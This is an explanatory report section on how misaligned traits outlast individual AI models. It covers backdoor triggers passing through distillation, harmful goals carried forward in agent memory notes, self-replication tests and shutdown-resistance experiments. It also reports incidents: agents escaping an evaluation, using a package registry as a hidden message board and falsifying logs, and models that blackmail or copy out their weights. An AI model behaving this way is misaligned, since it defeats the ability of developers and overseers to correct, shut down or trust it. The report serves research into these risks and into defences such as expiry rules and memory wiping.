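The most dangerous trait might be one that appears only in rare circumstances, since ordinary testing would miss it. The evidence on such traits is more reassuring. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger, which they did at least 99 per cent of the time. Students trained on text the teachers had written refused triggered requests only about 1 per cent of the time, roughly the same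 as the original models. Dang and his co-authors had a similar result with a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase, though they suspect they had trained that teacher too weakly.

Training on the teacher's full probabilities passed on the trigger much more effectively than training on its text alone. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. Suppose a teacher's training has raised the probability of "sorry" at some point in ordinary answers from 0.1 to 2 per cent. A student that sees only the text will meet the word about once in 50 answers, while a student trained to match the probabilities sees the 2 per cent probability every time. In the experiment by Mansurov and his co-authors, students that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text refused triggered requests 57.5 per cent of the time on average, and 85.5 per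 cent in the worst case, although their training data had no triggered examples. The trigger in this test was made of common words, which may have helped because parts of it appear in ordinary text.

A company that copies a competitor's model usually sees only the text that model produces, so it is less likely to pick up a hidden trigger. A developer has the full output probabilities of its own models, so it is most exposed to triggers in its own earlier models.

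The same researchers found that knowledge of test questions passed from teacher to student by all four routes they tried, including lists of numbers, but part of this evidence is weak. In one comparison, on 198 hard science questions, a small student of a teacher that had trained on the answers scored 29.8 per cent and a student of an ordinary teacher scored 28.3 per cent, a difference of three questions.

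### What the public record teaches new models

Published writing about AI can pass behaviour between companies that share no models, because developers collect much of the same web text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such writing by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only what the text said about AI. They then had each model act as an AI assistant and choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. One question was whether it would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, its own.

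A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding stories in which AI systems behaved badly raised it to 51 per cent, and adding stories in which they behaved well lowered it to 9 per cent. The added stories made up only about 1 per cent of the training text.

The good stories had the more reliable effect. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching stories, the good stories lowered the share of misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the bad stories made no difference. After post-training, the model with the good stories still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model, with both instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the bad stories also ended up better than the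 ordinary one, perhaps because later training could correct its faults more easily. But some other ways of adding bad stories did leave lasting harm.

The experiment tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so its results may not predict much about how a large model behaves with real tools. Still, they suggest that a withdrawn model could influence later ones without its developer's help. If GPT-4o's flattery becomes famous, descriptions of it will enter the text that companies use to train their next models. Language models wrote the stories in this experiment, so developers could also use an existing model to write better examples for the next one to follow.

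### When models do the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had contributed, so the figure is better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact level.

A model that leads a research project could widen every other route, because it may choose the training data, write the filter, design the rewards and decide which version to keep. People used to make those choices, and each gave them a chance to notice something odd and remove it. In the deletion experiment, the language model that checked the plans came from a different developer than the teacher, and it still found almost nothing. A checker from the teacher's own line might also share the fault it was meant to find.

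A research model can affect its successors without intending to. If it tends to prefer confident answers, it may choose confident training examples, reward confident replies and keep the version that sounds most confident. Each choice would look reasonable to a supervisor, but all of them would push the next model toward confident answers.

Automation also gives developers more capacity to check for inherited traits. Few teams have time to trace a trait back through ten generations or search every dataset for a teacher's hidden instructions, but models could do both continuously. A developer could also give these jobs to another company's model, since hidden traits seem to pass less easily between different models. It would then have to trust a competitor's model with its training data, and perhaps use a weaker model than its own.

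## Whether AI systems can carry goals forward themselves

When a trait passes from an older model to a newer one through training, the developer runs the training, even if the older model wrote the data. A model could also act on its own to make a goal outlast its current run. It could leave instructions where a later run will find them, copy itself to a computer that its developer does not control, or obstruct people who try to shut it down or retrain it. Leaving instructions is the easiest because it takes only a few lines of text and no special access. Copying a large model requires its weights and an expensive machine.

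### Notes for a later run

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file system or an email account, so that it can carry out tasks. Many agents now have persistent memory, a store of notes that the agent adds to while working and the software loads at the start of every session. The notes can outlast the model, because an operator can connect a new model to the same store when the developer retires the old one.

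Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a harmful goal can pass from one session to another through an agent's notes. In the first session, an agent had a misaligned goal that it could not act on because it lacked a permission or a tool, or the right occasion had not come up. In the second, an ordinary agent received an unrelated task, the first agent's notes and the means to act on them. The goal passed only if the first agent recorded it and the second carried it out.

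In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent judged a software team's folder of operating instructions to be a security risk. Its task allowed it only to read files, so it left a note saying that someone should delete the folder. The second agent's task was to save changes to the team's code, which gave it permission to delete files. It followed the note and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy.

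The researchers gave the agents these goals through the system prompt; the agents did not develop them on their own. For each model and scenario, the researchers ran an automated search for wording that produced the harmful action. One kind of prompt stated the goal outright and sometimes suggested carrying it into later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued and believed, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users.

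The harmful action occurred in 58 per cent of runs when the prompt stated the goal and in 18 per cent when it described only values. Das and colleagues tested 11 models, but these averages exclude Claude Fable 5 because the provider's safety filters blocked most of its scenarios. With the goal stated, the rate ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only values described, it ranged from 4 per cent for Mistral Medium to 62 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harmful action never occurred when the first agent had a neutral prompt instead.

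The 58 per cent figure partly reflects obedience, since some first agents were following a hint to pass the goal on. The 18 per cent figure is more informative, because those agents had to come up with both the harmful action and the idea of leaving a note. Neither figure is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, and Das and colleagues claim only that it can happen. They did not test goals that a model acquired in training, which might behave differently from goals in a prompt.

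The researchers tested how long a note stays effective by running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of the ten model-scenario pairs they tested, the memory grew substantially as these sessions added their own notes. In five of those eight, the later agent still took the harmful action nearly every time after all 100 sessions. The other three involved the most serious harms in this part of the study. In one, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro added a warning in the eleventh session that the note was malicious, and the goal was not carried forward. In another, the note gradually lost its effect as unrelated notes accumulated.

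The false estimates in the dark-room experiments faded because each newcomer changed them slightly. A written note stays the same as agents come and go, so it tends to keep influencing them until one rejects it. The test's design favoured persistence, though, because the sessions in between could add notes but not delete any. The test also covered a fairly short time. An agent that starts ten sessions a day would get through 100 sessions in ten days, whereas a dishonest sales culture can last for decades.

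Replacing the model did not reliably stop the goal either. The researchers had one model write the note and another, often newer or more capable, read it. If the first model records the goal with probability w, and the second acts on a note it finds with probability a, the chance that the goal passes is

w × a

Suppose a new model writes such a note only 20 per cent of the time but follows 90 per cent of those it finds. Tested alone, it passes the goal on 18 per cent of the time. If it inherits the memory of an older model that writes such notes 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 81 per cent.

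In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a colleague's work in two of eight runs when working from its own note, and in all eight when the note came from the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash. In a scenario about copying an AI system's weights to an outside computer, Sol's rate rose from one run in eight with its own note to five in eight with one from GPT-5 Mini. In half of the model pairs tested, the note worked at least as well on the new model as on the one that wrote it, and in the other half it worked less well. A developer that tests a new model with an empty memory would therefore miss some of what it will do with a customer's old notes.

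Das and colleagues also tried some defences, which made the passing of goals less common but did not end it.

### What agents have passed to one another outside planned tests

Agents have already left messages for later runs without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated, broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used an internal package registry, which stores software for programs to download, as a message board, and later agents read the notes and built on them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, so notes may have passed between different models.

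Das and colleagues describe the board as a channel that carried agents' goals into other sessions. It may have been one, but the agents were all working on evaluation tasks, and those that found no solution had gone looking for one. A later agent therefore probably already had the goal and got a method from the board. In the experiment with the deleted folder, by contrast, the second agent had no reason to delete anything until it read the note. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence that agents can create a shared memory that nobody gave them, but weaker evidence that a goal spread to agents that did not already have it.

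Agents can also pass messages to themselves within one long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task outgrows that limit, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. According to Das and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models had written unauthorised instructions into these summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. Das and colleagues also mention an early version of a Claude model that left hidden notes for its future instances.

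In a third case, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in the summer of 2026. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Das and colleagues cite AISI's report as an example of misaligned goals that persisted through such summaries. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had taken 19 such actions.

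A goal might also spread by persuasion. Das and colleagues describe other researchers' 2026 work on "mind viruses", goals that one agent talks another into adopting. In that work, a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. A goal in an agent's own memory notes can pass to a later agent without persuasion, because the later agent takes the notes for a record of its own earlier work.

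### Copying a model to another computer

If a model could copy its weights to a machine outside its developer's control, the copy would have the same learned behavior and no retirement date.

AISI's RepliBench tests measure the skills an AI system would need to carry goals forward itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

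AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves in real conditions. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and each covers one skill. A model that fails one of them probably cannot copy itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could complete the whole sequence. If copying took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, and a real attempt would also have to escape notice.

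In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran tests in which it told AI agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. In another test, the researchers gave it one prompt and did not intervene. It spread to three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, leaving copies on three continents. It passed the original prompt, including the instruction to spread, word for word to each new copy.

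Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But it was installing Qwen's weights, not its own. A model that runs on its developer's servers can't access its own weights through the API, so it would have to steal them before it could copy itself to escape retirement.

The researchers also made the task easier than a real attack by building the target servers with a single known type of weakness and no defences, naming the target in the prompt, and supplying the powerful graphics processors that the copy would need. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. The published success rates also leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 attempts, so counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. Refusals matter more here than in a test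 of skill, since a model that often refuses to copy itself when told to seems less likely to copy itself unprompted.

A copy also needs a processor to keep running. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one to two dollars an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copied model would have to earn that money, steal it, or hijack a machine whose owner might notice. RepliBench tests models on the identity checks that financial service providers use, and models have had trouble passing them.

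In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could self-replicate on cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes, which usually have poor security. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps but struggled to do them all in order. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to be able to complete the sequence alone by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

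Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's warning, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the concern reasonable but warned against treating it as a prediction. That caution is justified, because the warning extrapolates from simplified tests. Still, for anyone worried about lasting misalignment, the power of a small model that survives on neglected television boxes matters less than how hard it would be to remove, since nobody could switch off every copy at once.

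It is less clear whether any model would copy itself without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load on a service or keeping it running, and access to the computers involved. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tried to copy themselves. But an engineer with the same job might well start a second copy of an overloaded program, so this may show only that copying is a sensible way to do the work. AISI's 2025 report found no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

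There is no known case of a model escaping and continuing to run elsewhere. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026), who helped develop RepliBench, distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test, which have both happened, from full escape and "insider infiltration", which he calls hypothetical but perhaps close. Matthew Gray, another researcher, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, where the machines and software for running large models are already in place. An Albanian summary of the TechCrunch article, Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, reports that engineers had so far contained runaway agents by switching the models off.

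### Resisting shutdown and retraining

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

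Thorstad doubts that this shows the models have a goal of survival. The researchers told the models to finish a task, and the models had no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs.

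A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt explained that they could comply by continuing to fetch problems. They also stopped resisting when the prompt said the developer was shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a better one. This is the strongest evidence for Thorstad's view, because a model trying to survive should resist more when it learns that shutdown is permanent.

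One weakness in this evidence is that models may behave well because they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. The same problem affects AISI's finding that models did not spontaneously try to copy themselves.

If Thorstad is right, resistance to shutdown is still a fault, since people often give unclear instructions. But it would do little to make a goal last. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to solve more maths problems gains a few minutes, and the behaviour stops when the run ends unless the model leaves a note for the next one.

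Other experiments threatened the model's future or its values more directly. In one, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude Opus 3 on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, the model copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials when given the chance, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

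The experiment with Claude Opus 3 is harder to explain as an effect of the prompt because, although the researchers supplied the threat, the values under threat came from Anthropic's own training. Those values were good, but the same behaviour would get in the way if a developer needed to correct a harmful goal. The test cannot show whether a model with a harmful goal would defend it as firmly, and the researchers built the situation to give the model the opportunity to defend its values.

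There is also a general argument that models will resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the model is still running. Thorstad replies that a model may have several goals, which may include respecting what people want, so whether it resists depends on how it weighs them. He asks only whether models would resist even when their actions would lead to a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future, and he finds the evidence for that weak. A model pursuing a goal can do harm for years without causing such a catastrophe, so weaker resistance than he considers would matter here. His point about weighing goals still applies, so the outcome depends largely on what training has taught the model to value.

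In all these tests, the model had access to something that could affect its own future, such as a script, a supervisor's secrets or its weights. A model answering customers through an API usually has none of these. Its developer can retire it by ceasing to run it, and nothing the model does in a customer's session can prevent that, although its users may delay the retirement, as GPT-4o's did.

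## How long a bad goal lasts under each pattern, and what expiry rules would change

A goal that passes imperfectly from one generation to the next weakens at each handover, so its lifespan depends on how much survives a handover and how often handovers happen. If a generation lasts g years and retention is r, the share of the goal's strength left after t years is

r^(t/g)

and its half-life is

g × ln(0.5) / ln(r)

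This is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real company or line of AI models. It is useful because it puts a bank's sales culture and a model's trait on the same scale.

### Models and staff on one scale

In the ten-generation owl experiment, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6 to 21.1 per cent over the last nine handovers. That gives

r = (21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

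and a half-life of about 6.4 generations. With one successor a year the trait would halve in 6.4 years, and with four a year in 1.6 years. Vo and colleagues also give separate figures for their three chains, which work out at 5.4 to 7.9 generations. All of these leave out the first handover, when the trait lost 44 per cent of its strength at once. Counted from the original teacher, it halved in about two generations.

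Retirement records are a rough guide to the length of a generation. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) uses a census of 22 model retirements at three providers, in which the median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months (range 3.9 to 40.3). If a developer replaced each model only when it retired, the owl trait would halve in about 8.8 years. Real generations are usually shorter because developers release new models while the old ones are still in service. For example, GPT-5.1 came three months after GPT-5.

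In the moving-light experiments with people, groups that replaced a quarter of their members each generation kept about 89 per cent of the milder norm and 74 per cent of the extreme one per generation. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year takes about two and a half years to replace a quarter of them. At that pace, the milder norm would lose half its strength in 15 years and the extreme one in just under six. The earlier figure of 69 years for a workplace practice was based on recruits absorbing 90 per cent of it, but the retention rate for the milder norm works out to recruits absorbing about 56 per cent.

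Retention is almost the same for the milder norm and the preference for owls, so nearly all of the difference between 15 years and 6.4 years comes from the length of a generation. That favours the view that AI models end sooner than institutions. But the similarity in retention is probably a coincidence, since one figure comes from teenage boys judging a light and the other from small models continuing lists of numbers.

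A firm can also die before its culture fades. Where a goal can end in either way, the two rates add:

1 / T = 1 / T₁ + 1 / T₂

If the norm has a half-life of 15 years and a listed company has one of 12, the combined half-life is 6.6 years, about the same as for a model line with one successor a year. If the company half-life is instead 33 years, a figure that excludes mergers and departures from the stock market, the combined half-life is about ten years.

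Small differences in retention matter a great deal when it is close to 1. The table gives half-lives in years.

| Retention per generation | New generation every 3 months | Every year | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 69 | 172 |

A goal lasts slightly longer in a model line that keeps 99 per cent of it with each new model, every three months, than in a firm that keeps 90 per cent with each new generation of staff, every 30 months.

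### When a goal does not fade steadily

The formula assumes constant retention, but in the owl chains retention rose with each generation, so the trait may level off instead of disappearing. On the curve that Vo and colleagues fitted, which levels off, the trait halves once, about six generations after the first student, and never halves again. Constant retention would leave about 7 per cent of the trait after 20 generations.

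Outside the laboratory, a trait may not fade at all. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five developers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The audit began in September 2025 with four models, and a year later Facchini tested the successor to each. Every model, old or new, gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less famous universities.

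The size of the preference can be measured as the gap between the two groups divided by the spread of the amounts. On that measure, it went from 0.42 to 0.41 at Google (a retention of 0.98), from 0.37 to 0.34 at OpenAI (0.92), from 0.23 to 0.51 at Mistral (2.2) and from 0.24 to 0.77 at DeepSeek (3.2). In euros, however, the gap nearly doubled at OpenAI and shrank by almost a fifth at Mistral, so the same trait can seem to have grown or faded depending on the measure.

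These numbers are also rough because only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day, and the preference in the successor model of that pair, GPT-5.6 Sol, measured half as large when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. The finding that the preference survived in all four pairs is much firmer than any single ratio. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, since a famous degree may have some economic value, so this is evidence of a persistent trait but not necessarily of misalignment.

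Facchini's explanation is that developers train on similar data about how investors have behaved. If so, a new model learns the same preference from the data without needing to inherit anything from the old one, and replacing models more often would make no difference.

Selection can also push retention above 1. If user ratings strengthen flattery by 10 per cent in each generation, it doubles about every seven generations until something limits it.

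Deliberate removal makes a trait fade faster. If a trait has retention of 0.90 and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of finding and removing it in each new model, average retention across many model lines falls to 0.81 and the half-life drops from 6.6 generations to 3.3. Even fairly poor checks can therefore double the rate of decline. But a trait becomes harder to find as it fades. A tester who asked five questions with independent answers would miss the owl preference about 2 per cent of the time in the first student and 31 per cent of the time in the tenth.

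### Several routes at once

A goal needs only one way to survive. For an AI model, the routes include the successor's training data, a shared base model, saved text that the developer reuses years later, notes in customers' agents, and stored weights that someone restarts. If each has a 20 per cent chance of preserving the goal and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

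1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Closing one route completely lowers this to 59 per cent, and closing two lowers it to 49. Halving the chance on all five lowers it to 41 per cent, so modest precautions on every route can do more than closing two completely.

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the routes are probably not independent, because how careful a developer is may affect all of them at once. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 20 per cent.

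Institutions have parallel routes too. A dishonest sales practice can survive in the staff, the manual, the pay scheme, a buyer that takes over the business, or a rival that has copied it. The arithmetic is the same, which is one reason dissolving a firm does so little by itself to end the practice.

### Few model lines and many firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 30 per cent chance of keeping a dishonest sales practice for ten years. If they reform or fail independently, about 300 will still have it, almost certainly between 250 and 350. If they all use sales assistants from a single line of models with the same 30 per cent chance, either all of them will keep the practice or none will. The expected number is still 300, but if they all keep it, customers have no honest firm to switch to and regulators have none to compare with the others.

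With three separate model lines, the chance that all three keep the practice is 2.7 per cent, and the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent. Adding lines makes it more likely that some customers encounter the practice but much less likely that all of them do, so someone who mainly fears lock-in should want many lines. A single line has the advantage that one correction reaches every firm at once.

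There may be fewer independent lines than developers. In Facchini's audit, all five developers' models favored founders from famous universities, so a customer would have gained little on that trait by switching supplier. Firms that hire from the same schools and copy one another's pay schemes are not fully independent either, but they do have different staff.

### Expiry dates

A maximum length of service for models would shorten g but leave r unchanged. In the census that Ku and Siddiqui use, 17 of the 22 models retired within two years, so a two-year limit would have ended only five of them sooner. A shorter limit would do more, but mostly against goals that already fade. With retention of 0.99, replacing a model every six months instead of every year still leaves a half-life of 34 years. A shorter limit might also raise retention if developers had less time to test each model and relied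 more on the previous model's outputs.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner writes, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it. The paper compares the stop date to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it.

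Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an agent keeps the instruction someone gave it, but not that person's purpose, and keeps running after that person changes jobs. Staff turnover can therefore make a bad instruction last longer, because the one employee who knew why it existed has gone. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations discovered unapproved agents on their systems, and about four in five had no set way to retire an agent. A seller of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

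An article in Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, proposes a similar "authority lease" and adds that the lease should state what evidence the owner needs before renewing it, such as how often people had to step in. The evidence requirement matters because, if owners renew 90 per cent of agents each year without checking them, a bad agent has a half-life of 6.6 years, the same as any trait with retention of 0.90. Quarterly renewal would cut that to 1.6 years, provided people did not become more careless as requests piled up. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have a separate system record what each agent does, because an owner who relies on an agent's own account may renew on false information. OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs in the July 2026 incident.

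Expiry can also apply to single permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the system deletes every permission when its time limit runs out. An agent that delegates work can give the other agent a shorter limit but never a longer one. Presidents have escaped term limits by lending the office to an ally, and this rule would close the equivalent loophole for agents. The rule would not have saved the software team's folder in the experiment on agents' notes, because the second agent was given permission to delete files for its own current task.

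Approvals can expire too. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on aircraft certification to argue that every AI governance document should state which events end its validity, when someone must review it even if none of those events occurs, and who is responsible for starting the review. It claims that no current instrument does all this. Facchini also wants a change of model to trigger a new audit, because providers change models with zero to six months' notice, so a yearly audit may describe a model no longer in use.

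Forced replacement can hurt the people affected by a model's decisions. Groq, a company that runs other developers' models, recommends OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in place of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui had both models approve or decline the same 50 cases. The replacement reversed 19 decisions (38 per cent). Llama had approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved six. Repeating a case on the same model very rarely changed the answer, so chance explains little of the difference. But Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison after the data existed, and the two models ran with different settings.

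An applicant could therefore be refused in April when she would have been approved in March, even though nobody decided to be stricter. Replacing a model also makes earlier checks less useful. The old DeepSeek model in Facchini's audit favoured graduates of famous universities mainly by giving them more money, while its successor did so mainly by funding them more often. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought the problem had shrunk.

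### Clearing memory

Wiping an agent's notes would close one of the parallel routes. Das and colleagues tested two related defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario. With no defence, a harmful goal passed to the next agent in 71 per cent of runs. The rate was 34 per cent when another model read each note and blocked the suspicious ones, and 11 per cent when the researchers removed the memory tools and left only ordinary files.

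The reading model was better at stopping the more blatant goals. Across the ten models that Das and colleagues could test fully, it cut the rate from 48 to 14 per cent for clearly harmful goals, and from 68 to 40 per cent for goals that were wrong only in context. A note that tells the next agent to soften its user's emails looks much like an ordinary office policy, and a reader who sees only the note has little information for telling the two apart.

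Removing the memory tools worked better but did not work completely, because agents instead wrote the goal into files with names like "handover". The later agent could pick up the goal only if it came across the file during unrelated work, and it often did not. Results varied a lot between models. Without memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on none of the 15 goals it had passed on before, while Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed on all but one of the goals it had passed on before.

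These tests did not include wiping notes at regular intervals, but the case for doing so is fairly strong. Some goals stayed effective through 100 unrelated sessions, and a rule that deleted every note after 30 sessions would have ended them unless an agent had copied the note forward first. However, an agent without notes forgets what its user prefers and which repairs have already failed. Das and colleagues think that blocking all storage is probably impractical. They would rather have software check whether each action fits the agent's current task, and train agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider.

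### Deleting weights

Deleting a retired model would prevent anyone from restarting the developer's copy. With the invented figures, deletion lowers the chance that a goal survives from 67 to 59 per cent, but it does not affect successors that have already learned the goal. No experiment has measured the benefit, and deletion would not work for open-weight models.

The drawbacks of expiry are clearer. Investigators would lose the chance to trace a fault back through earlier models, which is one of the reasons for keeping weights. People affected by a model's decision would also lose the chance to test it. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule keeps the model available. A rejected applicant may be able to read the record of her case but not find out whether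 the model would have decided differently if she had a different name.

They mention escrow, in which a third party holds the weights, as one way to preserve access. If the holder could run the model for investigators but not for customers, escrow would close most of the route that deletion closes and still keep the evidence. The holder would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as it kept them.

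### A successor from elsewhere

Starting the next model from an unrelated base would lower r directly. There is good evidence that traits hidden in lists of numbers seldom pass between models with different origins. The evidence is weaker for traits that pass through ordinary language, and Facchini's audit suggests that changing developers does little about preferences that all developers' models learn from similar data.

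Europe's requirement to change audit firms is the closest existing rule to an expiry rule for AI systems. A new audit firm must examine the old accounts, but a new model takes over the work without checking its predecessor's decisions unless someone asks it to. An expiry rule would have to require that check to give the benefit that the loan officers in Argentina gave their bank.

For a developer, the main cost is pretraining a new base. A customer that changes developer avoids that cost but has to repeat its tests and accept different decisions from the new model. The 38 per cent reversal came from a change of developer. But OpenAI's smaller and larger GPT-OSS models disagreed on 30 per cent of the same cases, so staying with one developer does not guarantee consistency.

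### Training data without the old model's text

A developer could also exclude everything the previous model wrote from the next model's training data. The next model would then be less likely to pick up a bad goal through imitation or hidden signals, and the developer wouldn't need to suspect any particular goal. Filters that look for bad content have repeatedly failed to stop hidden traits, so the developer would have to select text by its source.

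It is hard to find out where text came from, especially on the web. Facchini proposes that every response identify the exact version of the model that produced it. The proposal is meant for auditors, but the same record would let a developer remove a withdrawn model's text from its own files. It would not help once someone had pasted the text into a web page without the label.

Watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's writing, could help check whether the exclusion had worked. Vo and colleagues describe earlier research in which models trained on watermarked text picked up the pattern, too weakly for ordinary detectors to find but strongly enough for a test designed to find it. An outside inspector with the right test could tell whether a supposedly fresh model had learned from its predecessor.

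The developer would give up a cheap source of specialised training material, such as the lessons o3 wrote for GPT-5. It would also lose the old model's good traits along with the bad ones, and would have to teach the new model from scratch whatever the old one did well.
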